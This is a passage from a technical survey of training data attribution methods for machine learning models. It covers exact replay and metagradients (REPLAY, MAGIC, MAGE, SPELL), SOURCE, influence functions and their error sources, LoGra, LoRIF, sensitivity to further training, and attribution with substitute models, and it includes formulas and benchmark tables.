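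In the earlier two-step example with test label 1, the test gradient at the final model is −0.5, so $u_2=-0.5$. The gradient on B was 1 and the learning rate was 0.5, so B's score is $0.5\times1\times(-0.5)=-0.25$. Going back through the step on B halves the vector, so $u_1=-0.25$. The gradient on A was −2, so A's score is $0.5\times(-2)\times(-0.25)=0.25$. The forward recursion gave the same scores, but it needs one vector for each training instance, while this program carried back only one.

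The program can compute the product $H_t u_t$ without building the Hessian by taking the dot product of the minibatch gradient with $u_t$ and differentiating the result. This takes a small multiple of the time of an ordinary backward pass.

Hara and colleagues tested the estimates on sets of 200 training instances, small enough to retrain without each instance in turn and compare the results. They used census records, newsgroup posts, and handwritten ones and sevens, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For logistic regression, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95. For a tiny neural network, the estimates were better than those from influence functions but not especially accurate. Tau was 0.75 on the census records, compared with 0.54 for influence functions, and 0.45 on both the newsgroup posts and the digits, compared with 0.37 and 0.27. The theoretical guarantee for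 neural networks doesn't help much, because its error bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of training steps.

The other problem is storage. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no one who had applied the exact backward calculation to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Hara and colleagues took 12,500 steps to make 20 passes through 40,000 images in minibatches of 64. Saving 300,000 parameters at each of those steps would take 15 gigabytes, and saving the smallest GPT-2 would take about 6 terabytes.

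Hara and colleagues therefore also tried storing and retracing only the last pass through the data. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the images this version ranked as most harmful reduced test errors about as much as removing those the full version ranked as most harmful. A follow-up, *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021), also aims to reduce the storage. But using only the last pass doesn't help with a language model that trains on each document once, because the last pass is the whole run.

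### REPLAY

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves the storage problem by recomputing the states. Its algorithm, REPLAY, computes metagradients, which are derivatives of a finished model's behaviour with respect to something chosen before training, such as the weights of the training instances or the learning rate at each step.

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps. During training, the program saves the state at the start of every block of 100 steps, for a total of 100 saved states. When the test instance arrives, the program loads the state saved at the start of the last block and re-executes the block's 100 steps, keeping all the states in between. It goes backwards through these states, deletes them, and moves on to the preceding block. It never holds more than about 200 states and re-executes each step only once.

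To use less storage, the program can divide each block into smaller blocks and apply the same procedure inside them. If it divides every block into $k$ parts, it needs at most $k\log_k T$ states and about $T\log_k T$ training steps in total. For 10,000 steps and $k=10$, it stores at most 40 states and runs each step about four times, including the original run. With Adam, one state of the smallest GPT-2 takes about 1.5 gigabytes. Storing all 10,000 states would take 15 terabytes, compared with 300 gigabytes for 200 states and 60 gigabytes for 40.

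It is difficult to start from the final model and undo one step at a time, without saving anything, because each step used a gradient computed at the earlier parameters, which the program is trying to recover. Some optimizers allow this in principle, but Engstrom and colleagues note that rounding errors cause trouble in practice.

At each step, REPLAY differentiates the optimizer's actual update. With Adam, the vector it carries back has extra components for the two running averages, so the derivative accounts for momentum and the rescaling of each coordinate. REPLAY therefore avoids data value embedding's approximations of the optimizer and the curvature.

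Differentiating through a training step requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needs 32-bit numbers or a similar format, and cannot use the specialised software that speeds up attention layers in language models. They applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Developers often train large models at lower precision and with that software, so an investigator would probably have to recover the states with the original software and do only the differentiation at higher precision.

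### Smoothness

Even an exact derivative may be useless for predicting how the test loss changes when a developer removes a training instance. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in the instance's weight, while removal reduces the weight from 1 to 0. If the test loss changes erratically over that range, the derivative at 1 is a poor guide to the effect of removal.

Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training programs often have this problem, and that many of the derivatives they computed were infinite. They therefore look for "metasmooth" training programs, in which the derivative changes only gradually as the developer changes the data. To test for this, they train one model on the original data, one on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and one on data shifted twice as far. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction during both halves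 of the shift, then average this agreement over all parameters, weighted by how far each one moves. The resulting score lies between −1 and 1, and higher scores mean a smoother program.

Ilyas and Engstrom made training smoother for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, by widening the network, placing batch normalisation before the activation functions and scaling down the final layer's output. These changes reduced accuracy slightly, from 92.8% to 92.4% in one CIFAR-10 experiment. With Adam, they add a small constant inside the square root, because the derivative of $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ becomes very large when $v_t$ is close to zero.

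These decisions about how to train the model have to be made before the test instance arrives. If a developer has already trained a model in the standard way, training a smoother version gives a different model, and attributions for the new one may not hold for the old one. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point was enough to make the rest of training smooth. An investigator could in principle use this to partly avoid the problem with an existing run, by stopping the backward calculation a few hundred steps before it reaches the beginning. The scores would then leave out the influence of data during those first steps. That influence may be considerable, since early data had an unusually large influence in the experiments with data value embedding.

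### MAGIC and single-model attribution

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY to compute the derivative of one test loss with respect to the weight of every training instance. It predicts the effect of removing a group of instances by summing their scores.

Ilyas and Engstrom also change what attribution is meant to predict. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds give somewhat different predictions, and the data cannot explain that difference. Most earlier methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the data order and all other randomness, so that the training data alone determine the model. They call this single-model attribution. The goal is to predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which is presumably what a publisher complaining about a particular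 chatbot's output wants to know. To predict the average behaviour instead, one can repeat the calculation with several seeds and average the results.

They tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with everything else fixed, and calculating the linear datamodeling score. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for ResNet-9, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, whereas the other methods' predictions were the wrong order of magnitude.

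The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the other methods were not designed to predict the behaviour of one particular model and because Ilyas and Engstrom chose smooth training programs. Even so, the gap is very large, which suggests that much of the other methods' error comes from their approximations rather than from a basic limit on what attribution can predict.

The predictions get worse as more of the training data is removed. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, who developed MAGE and SPELL, exact derivatives for a ResNet-9 scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, the score stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

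Gunn objects that random removals may not represent the cases people care about most, such as removing many closely related works by one artist. For example, in the earlier model with two identical training instances, each copy has almost no influence on its own, so their scores add up to almost zero, but removing both leaves the parameter at 0 and raises the test loss from almost 0 to 2. Gunn also points out that more compute cannot reduce this kind of error for a method that adds up individual scores. Retraining once without the whole group, with the same seeds and data order, directly measures the effect of removing it.

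### One backward pass for each test instance

The backward calculation starts from the test gradient, and every vector it produces depends on that gradient. Each new test instance therefore requires repeating the calculation over the whole training run, which takes three to five times the compute of training the model, although the saved states can be reused.

Repeating the training run is acceptable when many test instances form a single target, because one pass gives the influence on their total loss. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, use MAGIC this way to decide which demonstrations to collect for a robot. Their target is the loss on a small set of demonstrations of the task the robot will have to do. After each round of collection, they retrain and rescore all the demonstrations, because more examples of the same kind may be less useful. They then collect more of the kind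 with the highest average score. In tests on real robots with freely chosen tasks, this improved average performance by about 25% over spreading the same effort evenly across tasks that an AI model had proposed. Smaller rounds update the scores sooner but require more backward passes.

A sum of losses doesn't give separate scores for each test instance. If 500 users each report a different mistake, computing exact scores for every mistake takes 500 passes. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published MAGE and SPELL, which estimate all the scores from fewer passes.

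Both methods start the backward calculation from a weighted combination of test gradients. Because differentiation is linear, the result is the same combination of the individual lists of scores. Fifty passes with different combinations produce 50 lists, each with one number per training instance. The program then approximates the scores of every test instance by the best-fitting combination of these lists. In the one-parameter example, one pass would be enough for every possible test label, because all the test gradients are multiples of each other. In large models they are not exact multiples, but the gradients of similar test instances overlap.

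Finding the best mixture seems to require the unknown scores, because the program needs their dot product with each measured list. Chen and colleagues rewrite this dot product. If $u$ is a measured list and $v_q$ is the gradient of test instance $q$, then

$$Y_q\cdot u = v_q\cdot(Ju)$$

where $Y_q$ is the unknown list for that test instance and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the data weights. One forward-mode pass through training gives $Ju$, which is the same for every test instance. Each backward pass therefore comes with a forward-mode pass. The abstract says that the methods run at "no extra cost", but this leaves out the second pass.

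MAGE and SPELL choose the combinations differently. MAGE chooses the directions that account for most of the total squared length of the test gradients. This aims to keep the total error across all the scores small, so test instances with large scores count for much more. SPELL rescales the test instances so that each counts about equally, and updates the scaling after each pass.

Chen and colleagues compared both with individual stand-ins, using the ResNet-9 and the language model fine-tuned on children's stories (TinyStories). These are the linear datamodeling scores over 500 test instances, with 1% of the training data removed:

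| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual test instances as stand-ins | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

SPELL was the best of these methods, but with a fifth as many backward passes it scored only about half as high as exact passes (0.91 and 0.995).

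MAGE looks no better than random combinations in the table, but with 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its overall error was only 16% of the total size of the influence scores. The two measures give different results because some test images have far larger influence scores than others. Among 1,000 test images, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. With 500 passes for those 1,000 images, MAGE matched the exact method's linear datamodeling score of 0.92 on that quarter, while SPELL reached 0.76. On the quarter with the smallest influence scores, MAGE reached only 0.35 and SPELL 0.59.

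The length of a test gradient predicted almost perfectly how large the scores for that instance would be, so an investigator can tell which group an instance belongs to before running any passes. Gradients are much longer for confident mistakes than for confidently correct predictions, so MAGE is probably a better choice for investigating mistakes than its average score suggests.

If more test instances arrive later, an investigator can reuse the stored lists and the vectors $Ju$, and needs only the gradient of each new instance. The estimates will probably be less accurate, since both methods chose the combinations without using the new instances.

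### SOURCE: averages in place of the exact steps

An investigator who has a few checkpoints but can't repeat the run exactly can use SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues. It divides training into a few segments and assumes that within each segment the gradients and the Hessian vary randomly around fixed averages. The investigator estimates these averages from the segment's checkpoints.

Let segment $\ell$ have $K_\ell$ steps, an average learning rate $\eta_\ell$ and an average Hessian $H_\ell$. In the exact calculation, an earlier change in the parameters passes through a factor $(I-\eta_t H_t)$ at each step. SOURCE replaces all the factors in a segment with one matrix:

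$$S_\ell = e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}$$

This matrix shrinks a change most in the directions where the loss has the most curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a change in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks to less than 0.01% of its original size, because later training corrects it. In a direction with curvature 0.001, 99% of the change remains.

The training instance's own contribution during the segment depends on its average gradient $g_\ell(z_i)$:

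$$r_\ell(z_i) = \frac{1}{n}\,(I-S_\ell)\,H_\ell^{-1}\,g_\ell(z_i)$$

SOURCE multiplies this contribution by the matrices of all the later segments, adds the results over the segments, and takes the dot product with the test gradient at the final model. The factor $1/n$ reflects how often a random minibatch includes the instance. The investigator therefore doesn't need the seeds or the minibatch order, but can't use the scores to distinguish data from the beginning and the end of the same segment.

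Bae and colleagues used at most six checkpoints and three segments, on models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. They measured the linear datamodeling score with half the training data removed and at least five retrained models per subset. With a single trained model, SOURCE scored higher than TracInCP, TRAK and influence functions on every task. When they averaged the scores from ten trained models, it still scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

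SOURCE had the largest advantage when training stopped early or had two stages with different data. The task in the two-stage experiments was to attribute the final model's behaviour to data from the first stage. SOURCE can compute the first stage's contribution and carry it through the second, whereas influence functions cannot separate the stages. Developers usually train language models in several stages, so SOURCE could be useful there, although these experiments used only small sets of rotated digits and pictures in different styles.

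Bae and colleagues also found that approximating the Hessian accurately was important for good results. Leaving out the Hessian hardly changed the ranking in the HyDRA experiments, but Bae and colleagues compared their estimates with retrained models, which makes their finding the stronger evidence.

The linear datamodeling scores for SOURCE and MAGIC aren't comparable, because removing half the data is a much larger change than removing 1%, and because SOURCE predicts the average over training runs. Exact replay is better for explaining one particular model, if the developer kept what the replay requires and training was smooth enough. SOURCE is less demanding, and its compute grows with the number of checkpoints.

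### Training many models in advance

A developer can also do all the retraining before anyone has a test instance. They train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, perhaps half of it each time, and keep each model with a list of the data it used. Bae and colleagues mention several methods that retrain on subsets, including Datamodels and Data Banzhaf.

When a test instance arrives, the investigator runs it through every stored model. The simplest estimate of the influence of $z_i$ is the average test loss of the models trained without it, minus the average test loss of those trained with it. A positive result means $z_i$ helped. The estimate takes one forward pass per model and no gradients. It also works for any measure of behaviour, including whether an answer is correct, and doesn't require the training program to be smooth.

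The disadvantage is that this takes many models. With $M$ models trained on random halves of the data, the random error of the estimate is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the test loss across models. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then 1,000 models give an error of about 0.03. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 models, and many individual training instances have far less influence than 0.01. Kokhlikyan and colleagues had this problem with the reference values from their 100 fine-tuned models.

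A smaller collection of models can work for large groups of data. If the developer expects questions about publishers, they can include or exclude all of a publisher's articles together, so that each model provides evidence about the whole group. They have to choose the groups before training, but they don't need to know which outputs people will later ask about. Excluding articles together also measures the combined effect of removing them, without assuming that their individual influences add up.

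The developer must keep the trained models, because their recorded losses on existing test data don't show how they perform on a new test instance. A thousand copies of a classifier with 10 million parameters take 40 gigabytes. The results describe the average behaviour of models trained on half the data, which may differ from the behaviour of the model that users saw. For a large language model, training even ten extra copies would usually be too expensive, so a developer would have to use smaller models and hope that the same data influences them in similar ways.

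## Attribution when only the final model was kept

Some developers keep only the final model and the training data from a training run. An outside investigator who downloads an open model is often in the same position, because few developers publish checkpoints. Nobody can recover TracIn scores from the final model and the data, since two runs can end at the same model and have different scores. Leave-one-out influence is easier to estimate if the model is at a minimum of the training loss.

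### The influence function

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. Suppose that $\theta_T$ minimises the average training loss, and reduce the weight of one training instance $z_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the slope of the changed loss is again zero:

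$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_j;\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0)=\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. The minimum therefore moves at the rate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)$. Removing the instance altogether means setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/n$, and the dot product with the test gradient converts the movement into a change in test loss:

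$$I_{\text{IF}}(z_i,z_{te}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)$$

When $z_i$ is removed from the training objective, the parameters start to move in the direction of its training gradient. The inverse Hessian describes how far they move before the loss on the remaining training instances stops decreasing. They move farther in directions where the loss has less curvature.

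This formula does not include the training path. If the loss has only one minimum, every run that converges ends there, whatever its starting point and data order. Leave-one-out influence then depends only on two minima, one with the training example included and one with it removed.

Real runs seldom end at a minimum, and then the route does matter. In the earlier two-step example, the parameter finished at 0.5, while the average loss on A and B is lowest at 1. A second run, which started at −2 and used B first, also finished at 0.5. With test label 1, the scores are:

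| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, both runs | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Retraining, first run | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Retraining, second run | 1.875 | 0.375 |

Both runs have the same data and final model, so the influence function must give them the same scores. Its perfect match with the first run is a coincidence. If the test label is 0, the influence function gives −0.375 for A and 0.125 for B, while retraining gives −0.125 for A and 0.375 for B.

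Identical training instances also get identical scores, as they do with TracInCP, even if the model learned everything from the copy it met first.

### Five sources of error

The formula may be undefined for a modern network. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that developers typically stop training at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary, where the Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. They also add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to every eigenvalue, so the inverse becomes $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$.

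Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes what happens if training continues from the finished model without $z_i$, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch. A network with more parameters than training instances has many minima, and the starting point affects which one it reaches.
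- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from $\theta_T$.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. More training would then move the parameters even with all the data in place, and the formula ignores this movement.
- Linearisation error comes from extending a derivative in a straight line until the instance is gone.
- Solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse matrix only approximately.

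On tasks from regression to language modelling, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference between influence functions and retraining. For most networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller, so a more accurate solver would do little to reduce that difference.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, and they define a new target to match, the proximal Bregman response function. Its value is the set of parameters that minimises

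$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_j;\theta),\,f(x_j;\theta_T)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon L(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_T\rVert^2$$

Here $f(x_j;\theta)$ is the network's output on training input $x_j$, and $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one. For squared error, $D$ is half the squared difference. The middle term favors parameters that give a higher loss on $z_i$, while the other two keep the predictions and parameters close to those of the finished model. When $\varepsilon=0$, the finished model already minimizes the objective, so the definition doesn't require training to have converged.

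Other researchers have adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to explain what influence functions estimate in networks that have not converged, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks estimates of group influence against it.

The new target seems reasonable for finding mislabelled data, where the aim is to see which predictions depend on a suspicious example. It is less suitable for a copyright complaint, because a model never trained on the publisher's articles might differ in many other predictions too.

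### Solving for each test instance

In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe the calculation for one test instance in two steps. The investigator first computes the vector $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T)$, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training instance.

Building and inverting $G$ is impossible for a large network, so the first step needs a shortcut. LiSSA, an iterative method, starts with $r_0=\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T)$ and repeats

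$$r_k = \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T) + \big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{k-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The result converges to $v/\alpha$. Each repetition takes at least as much computation as a gradient on a minibatch, and the flattest directions converge slowly. If $\alpha$ times the smallest eigenvalue is 0.001, for example, halving the error in that direction takes about 700 repetitions.

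EK-FAC avoids the repetition. Like K-FAC, it approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices, but it then corrects the eigenvalues using measured gradients. Inverting this approximation is quick, but more computation cannot remove its error. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that this error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exact, so it omits one source of error.

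The second step is the bigger problem for large training sets. Computing every training gradient takes about as long as one pass of training, which often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*). An investigator can use one pass for many test instances by computing all their vectors $v$ beforehand, but any test instance that arrives later requires another pass.

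### LoGra: computing the training gradients once

The alternative is to cache compressed training gradients, as an investigator can with TracInCP. With a projection matrix $P$ that has far fewer rows than the model has parameters, the score becomes

$$(P\,\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T))^\top\,(PHP^\top)^{-1}\,(P\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T))$$

up to the factor $1/n$. The matrix in the middle is now small enough to invert. The developer can apply the inverse to the stored training gradients in advance, and each new test instance then needs one gradient, one projection and $n$ short dot products.

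LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, reduces the memory needed for the projection. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sketches of length 4,096, an ordinary projection matrix would take up about 128 terabytes. LoGra's matrices take up about one gigabyte because it projects the vectors entering and leaving each layer separately, as data value embedding does. To do this, it adds a small side branch to each layer. The branch's middle section starts at zero so that the model's outputs stay the same, and that section's gradient is the sketch.

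Choe and colleagues also explain why so much compression might do little harm. In the eigenbasis of the Hessian, a direction with curvature $\kappa$ contributes to the damped score in proportion to $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$. A direction whose curvature equals $\lambda$ gets half the maximum weight, and one with a hundredth of that curvature gets about 1%. Damping already suppresses low-curvature directions, so a projection that discards them should lose little. One version of LoGra therefore chooses its projection from the directions with the most curvature, using the same two small matrices per layer as K-FAC. The argument does not cover random projections, which discard directions regardless of their curvature.

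On Llama 3 8B Instruct and a billion-token dataset, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used a fifth as much GPU memory. Most of the speedup presumably comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them. Choe and colleagues could test accuracy against retraining only on small models, where LoGra was competitive with slower methods. For the 8B model, they judged the results by whether the top-ranked training texts resembled the model's output.

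To use LogIX (the software for LoGra) after training, a developer passes the training data through the finished model once more without updating the parameters.

### LoRIF: longer projections in less space

LoGra's stored vectors are still large, and shortening them makes the scores less accurate. *LoRIF*, which first appeared in January 2026, addresses this tradeoff with two further approximations.

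LoGra's sketch of one layer's gradient is a matrix with $d_1 d_2$ entries. LoRIF approximates this matrix as the product of two thin ones and stores only $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers, where $c$ can be as small as 1. In one layer of the smallest GPT-2, with projections that shorten each side of the gradient matrix eightfold, this replaces 36,864 numbers with 480. The approximation is crude, and with $c=1$ it keeps only 30 to 39% of the squared norm of the gradients in GPT-2 and in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. But the saved space allows a larger projection, which usually improves accuracy more than increasing $c$ does.

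A longer projection also makes the curvature matrix bigger. If each side is shortened only fourfold, the matrix for that one layer takes more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ in which the stored training gradients are largest. With $g_{te}$ and $g_i$ for the projected gradients and $\sigma_j^2$ for the total squared size of the training gradients along $v_j$, the score for a layer is

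$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g_{te}\cdot g_i \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,(v_j\cdot g_{te})(v_j\cdot g_i)\Big)$$

This is the ordinary dot product with most of the common directions subtracted.

The researchers tested LoRIF with GPT-2 and 232,585 passages from Wikipedia. They scored 487 test passages against all of them and calculated the linear datamodeling score with half the data removed. (One GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.)

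| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage | Time for all 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Dot product without curvature | 0.058 | 574.9 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
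| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |

At the medium and small sizes, LoRIF was about as accurate as LoGra with roughly a ninth of the storage. EK-FAC, which doesn't project the gradients, was still the most accurate, so compression does reduce accuracy. The curvature adjustment made a much bigger difference than the choice between LoGra and LoRIF. Without it, the same quantity of stored gradients scored only 0.058.

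The researchers also compared both methods with direct retraining on a smaller problem. They removed each of 50 training passages in turn from a set of 1,024 and averaged the effects over 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

Retraining was not feasible for OLMo-3-7B or for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, so the researchers used the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one step on the training examples ranked highest for a given answer, then measured how much the probability of that answer rose. On OLMo, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGra used 1,639 GiB of storage, and its top examples raised the probability by 0.55%. LoRIF's top examples raised it by 0.50% with 81 GiB of storage, or by 0.99% with 647 GiB. On Apertus, with 3.8 million examples, LoRIF's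 best result was 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra.

A language model then judged the top-ranked example for each of 1,000 queries. On Apertus, it rated 16% of LoRIF's examples completely irrelevant, compared with 41% of LoGra's. The judge compared only the texts, so an example it rated irrelevant might still have influenced the answer.

Both methods still require a first pass over the training data. Preparing the store took around 70 hours for OLMo on one H200 GPU and up to 200 hours for Apertus on two, even though the researchers cut every example to at most 1,024 or 512 tokens. These were fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than the text used in pretraining.

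### Sensitivity instead of contribution

The tail-patch score trains the finished model a little further. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose further training as the proper standard whenever an investigator has only the final model. They argue that the investigator can measure sensitivity, meaning how much the finished model responds to the presence or absence of a training instance, but can't go back to find out what the instance contributed during training.

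To measure it, they continue training the finished model on the full training set, and separately on the training set without $z_i$. The sensitivity is the difference in test loss between the two results:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z_{te};\theta_{\text{further}}^{-i}) - L(z_{te};\theta_{\text{further}})\big]$$

Subtracting the second loss removes the effect of training for longer. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random data orders. This standard uses the ordinary training loss, unlike the proximal Bregman response function, and Wei and colleagues consider this standard more general.

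Existing methods turn out to be approximations of this procedure. Suppose that further training is a single small move, kept small by a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times its squared length. Leaving out $z_i$ then shifts the result by $\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)/\lambda$, and the estimated change in test loss is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)$$

This is TracInCP with only the last checkpoint. Including the curvature of the loss gives the damped influence function, plus an extra term if the model has not converged. The usual methods leave out that term, and Wei and colleagues suggest that including it might improve them.

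Their experiments covered four tabular datasets (concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit risk and income), CIFAR-10 images, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training instances one at a time, continued training with 100 random seeds, and compared the results with the scores from eight methods.

The plain dot product agreed well with the effects of further training at first, but the agreement weakened as training continued. For influence functions that used LiSSA or a similar solver, agreement held steady or improved, but it never reached the dot product's best level. Curvature helped much more in the LoRIF experiments because they tested attribution against retraining from scratch, which gives curvature far more time to matter than a few more steps from the finished model.

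Agreement was much lower for every method on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular datasets. On SST-2, almost all the measured sensitivities were close to zero, with only one or two large values at either end. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement everywhere, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy data and found almost no correlation. This supports their view that the usual methods measure sensitivity, although they tested only two small regression problems. LoRIF reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 with leave-one-out retraining on text, so the relationship must depend heavily on the model and how it was trained.

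Sensitivity can still be useful for finding mislabeled instances. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a fifth of the SST-2 instances they were testing. One epoch of further training then separated the flipped instances from the others almost perfectly. On the income data, the separation was only moderately better than chance.

Sensitivity to further training is a poor measure of how much a training instance contributed to the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once the model has saturated on an instance. For example, if a chatbot has memorised a poem, a little further training with or without the poem may make no visible difference, even if the chatbot could never have recited the poem without training on it. Researchers have also not agreed on how much further training to use. Too little may have no measurable effect, and too much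 produces a different model from the one under investigation.

### Working without the model's parameters

All these methods need the final model's gradients, but the company behind a commercial chatbot may not release its parameters. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* assumes an outside investigator has the training data but not the model. The investigator trains a substitute on the same data, uses TRAK to compute scores from it, and hopes the scores apply to the original.

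The researchers tested this with a ResNet-9 that distinguishes cats from dogs. They calculated the linear datamodeling score by retraining the original architecture, while the attribution scores came from the substitute:

| Substitute | Size relative to the original | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
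| Tiny residual network | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.05 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar size. The same was true of GPT-2, where a substitute with two-thirds of the parameters did practically as well as a full-sized one. The study concludes that attribution is feasible if the investigator knows the general type of architecture. But knowing the type may not be enough, because ResNet-18 is also a residual network and did much worse than another residual network with a fraction of its parameters.

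Some companies let outsiders query a model but not inspect its internals. The researchers used such queries to train substitute models that imitate the original's outputs, and replacing the original with these substitutes hardly changed the attribution scores. However, two networks can give similar outputs and still have very different gradients.

They also computed TRAK scores from randomly initialised networks, without any training. These scores predicted the results of retraining better than chance, and averaging over more networks improved them. In another test, they compared a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the pretrained model it started from. The linear datamodeling score was 0.18 using the pretrained model's gradients and 0.16 using the fine-tuned model's. Choosing the best 60% of the fine-tuning data with either set of scores led to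 about the same loss on held-out text.

This is convenient for anyone choosing data before a fine-tuning run. It is less reassuring for someone investigating a finished model, because the pretrained model's gradients contain no information about how the fine-tuning went. The scores probably reflect which texts generally help a GPT-2 model predict which others. The researchers point out that the linear datamodeling score rewards this, since it compares predictions with newly trained models rather than with the particular model under investigation.

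## Choosing what to store before training starts

A developer can postpone most attribution work until somebody asks about an output, but has to decide before training what the run will save. Training overwrites any intermediate parameters and gradients that aren't saved, and only an exact repeat of the run can recover them.

### How the costs grow

In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd compare methods by how storage and computation grow with problem size. In the table below, $n$ is the number of training instances, $p$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $K$ the number of models trained on random subsets of the data. An entry of $np$ means that storage or computation grows in proportion to $n$ times $p$. Storage covers only what the developer keeps besides the final model and the training data.

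| Method | Storage | First test instance | Each later test instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | $np$ | $nT$ | $n$ |
| Training on random subsets | $Kp$ | $KT$ | $K$ |
| Influence functions | none | $np$ | $np$ |
| TracIn | $pT$ | $npT$ | $npT$ |
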